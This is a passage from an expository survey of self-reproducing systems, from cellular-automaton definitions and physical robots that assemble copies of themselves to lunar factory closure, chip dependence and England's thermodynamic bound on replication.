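The last condition should be easy to check, because tape cells don't change until a signal reaches them. The first is the hardest, because machines multiplying on a flat grid may collide. A simulation can check only finitely many generations, so a proof has to come from the design. Doubrovinski conjectures that some complete implementation meets all three conditions.

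The definition rightly excludes von Neumann's constructor and copier on their own, but it still admits some weak cases, as Doubrovinski acknowledges. Suppose a rule copies any string of code that touches a "catalyst" cell and places a new catalyst beside every finished copy. A string with one catalyst could meet all four conditions, although its entire machine is a single cell. Requiring that working machines be rare does not help, because a rule might copy code only beside one specific hundred-digit password. Almost no pattern would work under that rule, but the rule itself would contain the password.

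Doubrovinski therefore adds a measure of how much the machine contributes, which is the length of the shortest program that, given the rule, produces some machine able to do the job. This length is tiny for the catalyst and the password, but it might also be tiny for von Neumann's machine, because a short program could perhaps find a working machine by trying every pattern in turn.

A second measure avoids this by using the length of the shortest proof that some machine will keep producing copies forever. No finite search can establish that, so searching does not shorten the proof. But the result depends on which axioms the proof may use. Doubrovinski also expects, but has not shown, that von Neumann's machine would score much higher than a catalyst.

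### Whether universal computation is enough

Cotler and colleagues prove that a rule can support universal computation without supporting self-reproduction, by constructing a rule that can carry out any computation but in which nothing can reproduce. The two abilities had been linked in earlier work. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine contains a universal computer, and because the Game of Life can carry out any computation, people believed it had self-reproducers long before anyone built one.

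Their world is a single row of cells that serves as the tape of a Turing machine. Each cell holds a symbol, and some cells also hold a head, the part of a Turing machine that reads a symbol, writes another and moves one cell left or right. One head alone on a clean row can run any program. The rule then prevents heads from affecting one another in two ways:

- Heads that become neighbours halt for good.
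- A head leaves an arrow in each cell to show which way it went. The arrows on its own trail always point towards it. If it is about to enter a cell whose arrow points away, it has come to another head's trail, and it halts.

As a result, each head always stays between the starting positions of the heads on either side, and no head can make another. A head can write the same text along the row as often as its program requires, but text without a head never changes. Cotler and colleagues require a self-reproducing pattern to go through at least two different forms, so that its copies are active. Because every active copy here needs a head, the fixed number of heads limits the number of active copies.

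This requirement is weak, which makes the result stronger. Langton's loop and Byl's loop both meet it, so a rule in which nothing meets it cannot support even those loops. The example also shows the limits of programs that print themselves, which copy their own text but not the machine that runs it.

Sipper reports that in the late 1960s Alvy Ray Smith showed in two pages that universal computation is enough for self-reproduction. Smith was free to choose his rule, and according to Cotler and colleagues he chose one with the copying mechanism built in. His proof that a universal computer can reproduce under a suitable rule is therefore compatible with their proof that some rules are unsuitable.

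A stronger kind of universality does guarantee self-reproduction. Some rules can imitate every other rule on a grid of the same dimension, using a small block of cells to represent each cell of the imitated grid. Such a rule on a two-dimensional grid, for example the Game of Life, can imitate von Neumann's 29-state rule, including its self-reproducing patterns. Self-reproduction does not require this universality, however, because some reversible rules, which can run backwards as well as forwards, support self-reproducers but cannot imitate irreversible rules.

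The inventors of the heads rule designed it to prevent reproduction, so although it disproves the general claim, it doesn't show how often the claim fails. Whether self-reproducers exist is an open question even for Rule 110, a famous two-state rule on a single row of cells that is known to be able to carry out any computation. Cotler and colleagues conjecture that they do exist in Rule 110.

### Measuring by degree

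Adams and Lipson treat self-reproduction as a matter of degree and reject the search for a dividing line. The degree depends on both the system and its surroundings, so snowshoe hares score well in a northern forest, badly in a desert and worse in deep space. The measure compares two runs of the same world, one with the system present at the start and one with the smallest change that removes it. Each run's total is the amount of the system present, summed over time. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the first total to the second. Zero means that the system's initial presence made no difference to its future numbers, and a negative score means that it reduced them.

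They calculate the score for a ring of seven cells, where the pattern is three filled cells in a row. Over a 14-step cycle, the pattern appears 13 times if it was there at the start and 7 times if it was not, which gives a score of log(13/7), or about 0.62. On a ring of five cells under the same rule, the score is not positive.

Another example is something that grows exponentially from a seed, like a crystal, where seeds sometimes form unaided. If the chance of a seed forming this way is 0.1% per unit of time, the score is about 6.9. If it is 99.9%, the score is 0.13, because a seed would almost certainly have appeared anyway.

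This measure works for physical systems as well as grids, and can be applied without knowing how a system works inside. But it doesn't solve the problem of the infection rule. Adams and Lipson hope that trivial cases will have low scores, but they also say that a system has an infinite score if it can never arise unless somebody puts it there. A single infectious 1 on a blank grid meets that condition, so its score is infinite. The measure shows how much a thing's presence adds to its later numbers, which is useful for comparing populations, but not whether the thing or its surroundings did the building. Adams and Lipson say they deliberately set that question aside.

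*Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes another measure of the degree of self-replication. A system scores high if it gathers raw materials and makes its replica from them, and low if it joins complicated parts that somebody else made. By this standard, organisms score high and present-day self-reproducing robots score low, because a robot module with a microprocessor already contains most of the complexity of the finished robot before assembly starts.

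## Machines that assemble copies from ready-made parts

In a cellular automaton, the constructing arm always reaches the right cell, and each new cell is correctly aligned and stays in place, but physical parts can land crooked or fall off. A machine that assembles a copy of itself has to find each part, line it up, join it, check that the joint has formed, and release the finished copy. Since 1957 several groups have built machines that complete these steps, usually by leaving some of the work to the parts, the surroundings or a person.

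### Penrose's wooden blocks

The geneticist L. S. Penrose and his son Roger, a physicist, built the first known machines that assemble copies of themselves from ready-made parts. The elder Penrose wanted to know how simple a self-reproducing structure could be, since the earliest life might have used something similar. He wrote in Scientific American that they worked "without the encumbrance of prefabricated units" such as wheels and photoelectric cells.

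Penrose also set himself rules, which Freitas and Merkle quote. The structure has to assemble its copies from simpler units around it. The same units must be able to form more than one structure, but only a structure present at the start may multiply. He called this starting structure a seed.

His simplest model has two kinds of block, A and B, which can slide along a channel but cannot pass each other. When the channel is shaken, loose blocks collide without linking. If the channel already contains an A hooked to a B, this pair tips the blocks that hit it so that they can hook together, and more AB pairs form. The blocks can also link in the order BA, and starting with a BA pair produces only more BA pairs.

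Shaking brings the blocks together, the channel lines them up, and their shape determines whether they join. A block in the wrong position has nothing to catch on, so the blocks need no separate check. *From Idea to Reality* explains that Penrose thought every unit needs a neutral state and at least one activated state. An activated unit stores some of the energy of the shaking and passes its state on through contact.

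Releasing the copy is harder. When a structure copies itself by attracting matching parts to its surface, the copy has to come off before the next round can begin, and Freitas and Merkle identify the signal for this as the difficult point. Penrose solved it mechanically in a later model, whose seed is a pair of columns held together by two hooks:

1. A loose column joins one side of the pair. This undoes one of the hooks and sets a blocking device, so that the group can accept only one more column.
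2. Another loose column joins the other side and undoes the remaining hook.
3. The group of four comes apart in the middle, leaving two linked pairs.

Each pair contains one old column and one new one, much as each copy of a DNA molecule contains one old strand and one new.

Penrose also designed chains of any length that copy themselves this way. Solid objects are harder to copy because matching parts can't reach the parts inside. Freitas and Merkle cite the engineer Saul Griffith's suggestion that this is probably why organisms copy long chains, which then fold into solid shapes.

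Moore built another set of Penrose's blocks in 1962 and found that it operated "with reasonable satisfaction". The design still needs someone to shake the tray and cut more blocks.

### Jacobson's trains

Homer Jacobson of Brooklyn College started with an idea closer to von Neumann's robot. A motor would carry a sensor around a junkyard, pick up the parts listed in a plan and put them together. According to Freitas and Merkle, the main difficulty was that the motor would have to pick up another motor like itself and set it down accurately some distance away. In 1958 Jacobson avoided this problem by using self-propelled parts, which he built from model trains.

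Two kinds of self-propelled car, heads and tails, circulate in random order around a loop of track with several sidings. Copying starts when somebody places a head and a tail together on one siding. When a loose head comes past, the paired head signals its tail to switch the points, which sends the passing car into the next siding. The pair catches a loose tail in the same way. The new pair then takes over the copying, and the old pair switches itself off.

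Only one pair works at a time, so each cycle adds one pair, as with Greene's pattern in the Game of Life. The process ends when the cars or the sidings run out. A single mistake also ends it, because no other pair is active.

Much of the machine is in the track, which has a system for spacing the cars, stops at the ends of the sidings and switches that cut off the motors. Every loose head also already carries the instructions, so the parent doesn't need to copy them. Jacobson designed, but apparently never built, a more advanced version in which the parent would punch its plan into a blank card carried by the new car, giving the trains an equivalent of von Neumann's copier.

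Jacobson acknowledged this weakness. In *From Idea to Reality*, Taylor and Dorin quote his remark that living things are "complex assemblies of simple parts", whereas his models were "simple assemblies of complex parts". He suggested rating such models for elegance, giving higher marks to those with simpler parts and less equipment built into their surroundings.

### Robots that stack cubes

*Self-reproducing machines* (Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams, 2005) describes a modular robot that stacks cubes, from Hod Lipson's laboratory at Cornell University. Each module is a cube about 10 centimetres on a side, cut diagonally into two halves that swivel against each other. It contains a motor, a microprocessor and electromagnets that grip neighbouring cubes.

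Cornell's account, *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005), describes a robot made of four stacked cubes that builds a copy of itself. The robot bends over and sets its top cube on the table. Its other three cubes then pick up new cubes from feeding stations and add them to the one on the table. A robot cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy has to help, and it finishes by standing up. *Comprehensive Survey of Evolutionary Morphological Soft Robotic Systems* (2017) calls this self-assisted reproduction and distinguishes it from direct reproduction, where the parent does all the work, and multi-parent reproduction, where several machines share the work.

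The four-cube robot copied itself in two and a half minutes, according to Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves*. Owen (2005) reported in *New Robot Reproduces on Its Own* that a three-cube robot needed just over a minute.

The robot was fast partly because people placed each new cube at a known feeding point, so it never had to search for one. The table supplied power through contacts in its surface. Sensors detected when a cube had attached, and the electromagnets could release cubes on command. Balance was harder, since a stack can topple when it leans over to fetch a cube. Lipson said that robots with more cubes would run into practical difficulties.

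Every loose cube also contained the complete program for reproduction. Von Neumann's machine has to copy its tape for each offspring, but someone had already loaded the Cornell robot's program into each cube. The robot therefore demonstrates assembly without inheritance from parent to offspring.

Zykov, Mytilinaios and colleagues (2007), in *Evolved and Designed Self-Reproducing Modular Robotics*, then asked how many different robots could reproduce in this way. According to *Simplicity may be key to robotic self-reproduction* (2007), the team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies designs and keeps the best ones. The algorithm first searched for a flat robot whose shape would let it pick up modules and drop them in the right places, and then for a sequence of movements that would produce a copy. It found three robots that could make complete replicas of themselves. Designing such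 sequences for three-dimensional robots was still very difficult, so the team worked those out by hand. The team hoped to achieve copying through several generations but had not yet done so.

The same article suggests that complex machines may reproduce more easily if they consist of many simple, identical units, and compares the cubes to the 20 kinds of amino acid in living things. The cubes are identical, but each is more complex than an amino acid because it has a motor and a program.

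### Starting from simpler parts

Gregory Chirikjian, a roboticist at Johns Hopkins University, made a similar objection at the time. He told the science journalist Peter Weiss that the Cornell robot put complex parts together in a trivial way, and that he would be more impressed by a robot that assembled simple parts into something more complex. His group had already built prototypes for a self-reproducing system on the Moon, using Lego robot kits and magnets that helped the parts line up.

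In *Robotic self-replication* (2007), Lee and Chirikjian followed his advice with a robot that assembles six subsystems into an exact working replica of itself. No subsystem is itself a robot, as each Cornell cube nearly is, so more of the finished machine's complexity comes from how the parts fit together. To measure this, they count the active elements in each subsystem and the connections between subsystems. Their measure of the degree of replication depends on how evenly complexity is spread over the parts and how complex the whole robot is compared with one part.

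With simpler parts, the robot has to make more joints, and it can go wrong at each one. Lee and Chirikjian's robot had help from its surroundings, which they call partially structured. They conclude only that the prototype "hints at the feasibility" of autonomous machines that copy themselves from many very basic components.

In 2022 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a different compromise in *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms*. The system's parts are small lattice blocks called voxels, which pass power and data to one another. A string of voxels forms a robot that crawls like an inchworm over a growing structure and adds more voxels to it. Because the robots and the structure are made of the same kind of part, the robots could also build more robots, or larger ones, when that would speed up the work. The regular lattice makes alignment easier,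 because a robot can find its position by counting blocks. The group said a fully autonomous version was still years away.

### Robotic Budding

All these robots depend on surroundings arranged to help them. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Lipson's current laboratory at Columbia University, instead used loose modules scattered around an open workspace.

Each module has two rigid triangular segments connected by two motorised joints, so it can lie flat or fold up. It carries its own battery and microcontroller. Five permanent magnets at each end let either end dock with either end of another module. The magnets pull the modules into final alignment, but only at close range, because the attraction falls off with the fourth power of distance.

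The team built two robots from this module, a three-module "trilobite" and a five-module "seal" with rear flippers. The seal reproduced as follows:

1. A person watched the parent and five loose modules, and steered the parent from a laptop with three commands: step forward, turn left and turn right.
2. The parent moved up to each loose module in turn until the magnets caught. After five dockings, it was part of a ten-module body.
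3. The five new modules, which had been lying flat, folded into the shape of a seal while still attached to the parent.
4. The person triggered a programmed sequence in which parent and offspring pulled in opposite directions until the magnets between them gave way.
5. The offspring made several turns on command, which showed that it could move independently.

The trilobite did the same with three loose modules. Both robots assembled their offspring flat and folded it later, as organisms do with the chains they copy.

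Separation is delicate because the joints that must separate use the same kind of magnet as the rest. The Cornell cubes could switch off their electromagnets, but these robots have to move so that they pull one joint apart without breaking the others.

Zhang and colleagues require the parent and the offspring to have the same pattern of connections between modules. They note that this is necessary but not sufficient, because a flat body and a folded one can have identical connections. They also introduce a "module-provenance segregation index", σ, which measures how completely the old and new modules end up in separate robots. For robots of n modules each:

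σ = (original modules in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2n

For the seal this is (5 + 5)/10 = 1, and for the trilobite (3 + 3)/6 = 1. In both cases the parent kept all its own modules, and the offspring consisted entirely of new ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the process to budding, in which a parent grows an offspring and sheds it, rather than to cell division. Penrose's four columns would score (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, because each pair keeps half of the seed.

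The index depends only on where the modules end up, so it would also be 1 if a person took five new modules out of a box and built a seal by hand next to the old one.

A person decided where the Columbia robots went and when they docked. The person also judged by eye whether a dock had succeeded, since the modules have no force or current sensor to confirm it. Neither the Columbia robots nor the Cornell robot finds its own parts. The Cornell robot needed no steering, but its cubes had to be in known places, while the Columbia robots can use modules lying anywhere nearby if a person finds them.

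The results also include only one successful demonstration for each robot. This is weak evidence of reliability, because even a procedure that fails nine times in ten can succeed on the first attempt. No offspring has yet gathered modules and made a robot of its own. Zhang and colleagues say the offspring has the hardware to do so, but the NASA team's Fertility Test requires the offspring to actually reproduce. Zhang's team is working on autonomous control, repeated trials and a second generation.

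### Clusters of frog cells

In 2021 Sam Kriegman and colleagues reported that small clusters of frog cells can gather loose cells into new clusters. *Team builds first living robots that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) describes how the clusters swim around a dish of loose stem cells taken from frog embryos and push some of them into piles. Within a few days, the cells in a large enough pile develop into a new cluster that can also swim and make piles.

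On their own, the clusters form spheres of about 3,000 cells. A sphere can produce offspring, but the line usually dies out after that. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to test billions of shapes in simulation for ones that would keep reproducing longer. One of the best was a C shape, whose open mouth collects loose cells as it moves. When the researchers sculpted real clusters into this shape, the line continued as far as great-great-grandchildren. Solar Daily reports that 48 further runs of the algorithm also produced swarms that could reproduce, with various starting shapes.

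Whether this counts as reproduction is disputed. The case for it is that the offspring resemble their parents and can make offspring of their own. The clusters also build their offspring from separate material around them, as von Neumann's robot would, whereas ordinary cells grow and divide.

The main objection is that the new cluster inherits nothing from its parent, which only pushes loose cells together. The cluster's genes and body both come from the frog embryos that supplied those cells. The C shape isn't passed on either, because the piles grow into spheres whatever the parent's shape. The clusters would therefore fail Doubrovinski's test, because the parents pass on no code.

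This objection is right about heredity, but it also applies to the Cornell cubes and Jacobson's trains, whose parts also contain their instructions before assembly. Anyone who accepts those machines as self-reproducing has little reason to exclude the frog clusters, which have also produced more generations than the robots have. In all three cases, the parent reproduces an arrangement of parts.

### How much the parts already do

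| System | What each supplied part can already do | What brings the parts together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penrose's simplest blocks | Tip over and hook on | Someone shakes the channel | New pairs while loose blocks last |
| Jacobson's trains | Drive itself; heads also carry the plan | A loop of track | One new pair per cycle |
| Cornell cubes | Swivel, grip and run the whole program | The robot fetches them from feeding points | A four-cube copy in two and a half minutes |
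| Lee and Chirikjian's robot | Serve as one of six subsystems | The robot, in partly structured surroundings | A working replica |
| Robotic Budding | Move, dock and power itself | A person steers the parent | One offspring for each of two designs |
| Frog-cell clusters | Live, stick together and develop | The clusters push them into piles | Up to four generations |

Most of the difficult work went into making the parts, before copying began. The Columbia robots have to bring five modules together and fold them, but somebody else made the ten motors, fifty magnets, five batteries and five microcontrollers inside. The robots make none of their own components, so in terms of closure every module is a vitamin part.

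*Evolution of Things* (2011) makes the same distinction. Robots with a stock of modules can make working copies of larger bodies, but copying the modules themselves was then "so far unsolved, even in principle". "Even in principle" is too strong, since factories already make such modules, but no robot in the table comes close to making them.

To describe this dependence, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed the term *Rahmen*, or frame, in 1967. According to *More Recent Developments*, the frame is everything outside a self-reproducing system that it needs to work, including energy, information, tools and prefabricated parts. The more complicated the frame, the less autonomous the system. For the seal, the frame includes the factories that make its magnets, motors and chips, as well as the person at the laptop.

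## Making every part from raw materials

A machine that did not rely on outside factories would have to make all its own parts from ore or soil. Engineers have studied this problem mainly for the Moon, because launch costs make it expensive to send material there.

### Why closure is a circular condition

Freitas and Gilbreath's test of closure is whether a factory could make every piece of itself, down to the last component. Ellery adds that it must also make all the tools it uses to make those pieces. A motor, for example, needs wire, and the wire needs a machine to draw it. That machine has its own motor and steel dies, and making the dies requires a furnace and a grinder. Closure is complete only when the factory's machines can together make all the parts and tools, as well as one another.

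Ford's River Rouge plant near Detroit came close to making every part of a car from raw materials. Freitas and Merkle describe it as taking in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber and producing finished cars. But to reproduce itself, the plant would also have had to make its furnaces, presses and 100 miles of internal railway.

Each tool adds parts to the list. The list stops growing if the tools for making each kind of part add, on average, less than one new kind. Otherwise it grows forever. Suppose a first design has 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for each kind add half a new kind on average. The first 1,000 kinds add 500, those add 250 more, and so on, until the list settles at 2,000. If each kind adds 0.9 of a new one, the list settles at 10,000.

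Georg von Tiesenhausen, a NASA engineer, and Wesley Darbro argued in 1980 that a finite set of machines can make every kind of part found in existing machines, because the number of kinds is finite and one machine can make several. This is true, but the set could be as large as the world's industry. The NASA team concedes that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be. Ellery thinks the only way to achieve closure is to use as few different materials, parts and processes as possible.

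### Measuring closure

A factory that makes all its own parts and tools still depends on outside supplies if it imports materials, energy or information. A lunar factory operated by radio from Earth, for example, would be importing information. The NASA team asks whether a factory can make each part, whether it can make enough of them, and whether it can make them fast enough. If a factory contains 40 motors and takes two weeks to make one, it can make all its motors, but it will need at least 80 weeks to copy itself.

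Ellery (2025), in *Vertical Closure Constraint for Self-replicating Machines*, also measures each process's output relative to its input. This matters for consumables such as the hydrofluoric acid that the NASA design uses to extract elements from lunar minerals. Fluorine makes up only 174 parts per million of lunar soil, so replacing one kilogram of lost fluorine would take about six metric tons of soil.

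A single percentage for closure can mislead, because it depends on what one measures. Suppose a one-ton machine has 1,000 parts of 100 kinds, and the only parts it cannot make are 20 chips of 10 kinds, which together weigh one kilogram. Its closure is 99.9% by mass, 98% by number of parts and 90% by kind of part. The percentage by mass matters most to whoever pays to transport the missing parts, and the percentage by kind matters most to whoever has to design machines to make them.

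At 95% closure by mass, one ton of imports supports 20 tons of machinery, but imports still limit growth. A 100-ton factory that could double every year would need 5 tons of vitamin parts for its first copy. If 5 tons arrive every year, the factory gains 100 tons a year and reaches 1,100 tons after ten years. To keep doubling, it would need 10 tons in the second year, 20 in the third and 2,560 in the tenth, and it would then reach 102,400 tons. At 99% closure, the same 5 tons would support 500 tons of new machinery a year, but growth would still be linear and would depend on imports until closure reached 100%.

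### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979 a NASA working group considered how to make a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery from Earth. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that ordinary machinery would take 6,000 years, and self-reproducing machinery less than 20. A study the following summer designed a factory to do it.

The 100-ton seed would unfold into a disc 120 metres across. Paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the factory and carry the soil to chemical plants, which extract the elements. Other machines cast parts in basalt, iron and aluminium, and finish the most precise ones with lasers. Assembly robots put the parts together, and mobile robots use the assembled products to extend the factory at its edge or to make repairs. A roof of solar cells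 supplies the power.

| Subsystem | Estimated mass in tons |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3 to 76.4 |
| Fabrication of parts | 0.1 to 20.4 |
| Assembly, storage and transport | 6.1 to 7.2 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar roof | 22 |
| Total | 63.1 to 145.6 |

The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much. The estimates in the table are consistent with that figure, but they are very rough and are weakest for electronics. The team lists 3 tons of equipment for making electronics, but its lower figure for all fabrication is only 137 kilograms, so the lower total must leave that equipment out.

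The team also chose the one-year copying time, by sizing the machines to produce 100 tons a year. Each of these working years counts as two calendar years in the team's growth table, presumably because the Sun is down for half of each lunar month. The first working year is spent unpacking and paving. After ten working years, there would be 512 factories if each builds its own copy, or 12,367 if all of them work together on each new copy, because every copy then starts contributing sooner.

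The team devised a procedure for finding gaps in closure. Designers start with a rough design and ask eleven questions about it. These cover whether the system can assemble all its machines and their subassemblies, make all their parts, extract all the materials, mine all the minerals, and transport, inspect, store, repair, control and power everything. Wherever the answer is no, the designers add a machine to fill the gap and ask the same questions about that machine. They also ask each question about quantity and speed, and finally trim any surplus capacity.

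Freitas and Merkle compare this to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Correcting one number changes the letters, which may make another number wrong. The NASA team thought its procedure workable in theory but cumbersome.

### How much the factory could make for itself

The team cited earlier studies estimating that a factory on the Moon could meet 90 to 96% of its own needs. The vitamin parts, which would have to be supplied from outside, included microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. However, those studies dealt with factories that make products rather than more factories, so their figures may not cover all the tools needed to build another factory.

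The team's own calculation was about chemical elements. For each element, it worked out how much soil the factory must process to build one kilogram of machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

Supplying an element for each kilogram of machinery takes O/(E × I) kilograms of lunar soil, where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team took to be 93%. Lunar soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so machinery that is 1% copper needs about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram. If it is 1% aluminium instead, less than 200 grams of soil can supply the aluminium. This favours aluminium over copper for wire, which the NASA factory would insulate with basalt thread. The same soil can supply all the elements, so the total needed is the amount for whichever element requires the most soil.

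Freitas and Zachary (1981) report the results for three possible mixtures of elements:

| Mixture | Number of elements | Kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, at full closure |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that US industry consumes | 84 | 2,984 |
| A simpler estimate of US consumption | 28 | 1,631 |
| The lunar factory's own design | 18 | 45 |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil are enough for more than 90% closure. The last few percent require many times more soil, so Freitas and Zachary suggest it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest.

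These figures show that the Moon has the raw materials, but not that a 100-ton factory could turn them into parts. For example, silicon makes up a fifth of lunar soil, yet chips top the list of vitamin parts, the ones a self-reproducing system can't make for itself.

The team proposed to develop the factory in three stages. Robots would first assemble more robots from large subassemblies, then assemble them from smaller components, and finally build the machines that make the components. NASA's next leadership did not fund the plan. Lee and Chirikjian's robot, which assembled six subsystems about 25 years later, corresponds roughly to the first stage.

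### RepRap, a printer that printed some of its own parts

In 2005 Adrian Bowyer started a project at the University of Bath to design an open-source 3D printer that could print parts for more printers. He called it RepRap, short for "replicating rapid prototyper". The printer builds objects from layers of melted plastic.

According to Ellery, RepRap can copy only its plastic parts, its simplest structural components. It cannot make its "vitamin" parts, which are the threaded metal rods that stiffen the frame, the fastenings, the motors, the electronics and computer, and the sensors. RepRap therefore makes one of its six classes of component. Counting individual pieces would give a different share, which would depend on whether every screw was included.

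RepRap also cannot assemble its parts, find raw materials or generate energy. It is almost the reverse of the Columbia robots, because it makes some components but people have to join them.

### Why chips are the hardest gap

Chips weigh very little, but making them takes a lot of heavy equipment. Freitas and Merkle estimate that a chip-making machine weighs about 35,000 times as much as the few ounces of chips inside it. Ellery says that a chip factory costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 physical and chemical processes and a large stock of reagents. Its machines also contain chips, so the first chip factory on the Moon would need imported chips.

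A small factory would therefore do better to import its chips. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) proposes importing them at first and moving in stages toward making every part on site. The first shipment would weigh 7.7 tons, less than a tenth of NASA's seed. It would contain a power station, five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people operate from Earth.

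This equipment cannot copy itself. It builds a second generation of cruder machines, which weigh two and a half times as much because they are made of poor alloys. Later generations improve:

| Generation | Where its electronics come from |
|---|---|
| 1 | Earth, inside finished machines |
| 2 | Earth, as finished units, with a few crude components from the Moon later on |
| 3 | The Moon aims to make 90%, and Earth supplies the chips |
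| 4 | The Moon aims to make 95%, and builds the machines that will make chips |
| 5 | The Moon aims to make 99%, including its own chips |
| 6 | The Moon makes everything |

Metzger and colleagues require closure only for the whole network of factories, so no single factory needs the means to copy itself. One laboratory could make chips for the whole Moon, just as a few places supply industry on Earth. This spreads the weight of the chip-making equipment over many factories.

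In the model by Metzger and colleagues, landing a total of 41 tons leads to 40,000 tons of machinery after six two-year generations. A slower version lands only 12 tons and ends with 156 tons, because it postpones most of its growth until after full closure. Electronics make up about 390 kilograms, or 5%, of the first shipment. At that proportion, 40,000 tons of machinery would contain 2,000 tons of electronics, almost 50 times the total mass landed in the fast version. They therefore think a growing industry must eventually make its own chips.

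The model does not show that the machines could make all their own parts. The percentages of electronics in the table are targets that Metzger and colleagues fed into the model, not results. The fast version also assumes printers that lay down 0.5 kilograms an hour, while commercial ones managed 0.10 to 0.15. At the commercial speeds, a generation could take ten years instead of two. If the robots took three times as long to do assembly, the landed mass would double to about 83 tons, unless the generations became longer. The costs of developing the machines and operating them from Earth are not included. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it is best read as a guide to which quantities matter most.

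### Doing without chips

Ellery would avoid the problem by replacing chips with vacuum tubes, the switches and amplifiers of early computers. In *Building Physical Self-Replicating Machines*, he proposes that 3D printing would amount to universal construction if it could produce electric motors and vacuum tubes from lunar materials. In *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, he says that making solid-state electronics on the Moon "would be virtually impossible".

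Ellery's plan starts with motors because so many other machines are arrangements of them. Lathes, mills, drills, pumps, rovers and 3D printers all need motors. He concludes that a system able to print a complete motor, with its sensors and control electronics, could print almost any machine. That goes too far, since a factory also needs furnaces, chemical plants and hard cutting edges. Ellery also says that printers reduce the need for other machine tools but do not remove it.

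Giving up chips also makes it harder for the factory to control itself. Ellery acknowledges that his scheme rules out present-day computer technology and software. The NASA team estimated that its seed would need about 272 billion bits of memory. If each bit took one vacuum tube weighing one gram, the memory alone would weigh 272,000 tons. Magnetic storage could hold most of the data, but tubes would still have to do the processing.

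People on Earth could take over some of the control, but Ellery argues that they could not keep up with a fast-growing population of machines. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery (2025) says that a self-reproducing space probe would need sufficiently capable AI, but he has not shown that vacuum tubes could run it. His scheme makes closure of parts easier but closure of information harder.

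### What Ellery's group has built

In 2016 Ellery concluded that physical self-reproducing machines "are within reach", and in *Technosignatures* he calls them a near-term capability. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (Ellery, 2020) describes printed motors as the key to building one, so his group's progress on motors is a fair test of both claims.

The group's early motors used wires that shorten when heated. They turned only about once a second, because the wires had to cool between strokes. The group then switched to conventional designs, and Ellery told the interviewer for *Self-Replicating 3D Printers* that he expected a fully printed motor within a few months.

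Ellery, Elaskri and colleagues (2025) describe a working direct-current motor in *Experiments in 3D Printing Electric Motors*, made from printed parts that they assembled by hand. It performed poorly, mainly because of the coils. A motor needs many turns of wire packed closely together, which printers are bad at making. The group tried a printable plastic filled with copper, but it developed hot spots at 3.4 volts, below the 12 volts the motor runs at. They built the coils from layers of copper instead.

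The magnets and the rotor worked better, but neither was made from anything like lunar soil. The rotor was a commercial plastic filled with iron particles. Oak Ridge National Laboratory printed the magnets from rare-earth metals, although Ellery wrote in 2016 that making such high-performance magnets from lunar material was unrealistic. The group has also built a motor that uses coils instead of permanent magnets. It needs no rare earths, but it needs more coils, which are the hardest part to print.

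Another group has since printed a motor more successfully. MIT News reported in February 2026 that MIT researchers had printed a linear motor, which moves in a straight line, in about three hours and only had to magnetise it afterwards. This suggests that the coil problem can be solved, but the team used a modified commercial printer and specially prepared materials, so its motor is not much closer to closure.

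Ellery's group has also worked on other parts of the plan. Carleton University lists 2024 papers on printing a magnetron, a vacuum tube that generates microwaves, and on extracting aluminium from imitation lunar soil. *3D-Printing Mechatronics Components for Reconfigurable Robotics* (Sankar, Walls Perez and Ellery, 2024) covers printing robot components.

These are steps towards making individual parts, but closure requires the parts to make one another. A first small loop would be a printer that ran on motors it had printed from lunar materials and could print and assemble the motors for the next printer. The 2025 motor required a commercial printer, commercial plastic and manual work. The group's results do not rule out full closure, but they do not support the claim that it is within reach.

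## The energy that copying costs and how machines obtain it

Even a factory that made all its own parts would stop if its power failed. The energy it needs depends mostly on engineering, and better designs can reduce it. Physicists have also looked for a minimum that no design can go below.

### The least heat a copy can give off

A bacterium readily becomes two. The laws that govern atoms work equally well forward and backward in time, so two bacteria could also turn back into one bacterium and some broth, but this is so unlikely that nobody has seen it happen. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), the physicist Jeremy England used this difference in likelihood to calculate the minimum heat that self-replication must release.

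The argument relies on entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements of a system fit what an observer can see of it. The total entropy of a system and its surroundings does not fall, on average. Heat raises the entropy of the surroundings by the amount of heat divided by the temperature. England's derivation has three steps:

1. Suppose a system at a steady temperature T goes from one exact arrangement of its atoms to another and releases heat Q. The forward change is then exp(Q/kT) times as likely as the reverse. Here kT is the typical energy of thermal motion, about 4.3 × 10^-21 joules at the temperature where the bacterium *E. coli* grows best. A change that releases 10 kT is about 22,000 times likelier forwards than backwards.
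2. No observer can follow exact arrangements, so England groups them. State I contains one copier and its raw materials, and state II contains two copiers. Averaging over each group turns the equation into an inequality: Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(probability of I → II / probability of II → I). ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, in units of Boltzmann's constant k.
3. In any short interval, the chance that a copier makes a copy is proportional to its growth rate, g. The chance that the new copy falls back into the materials it came from is proportional to its decay rate, δ.

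Putting these rates into the inequality gives England's bound:

Q/kT + ΔS ≥ ln(g/δ)

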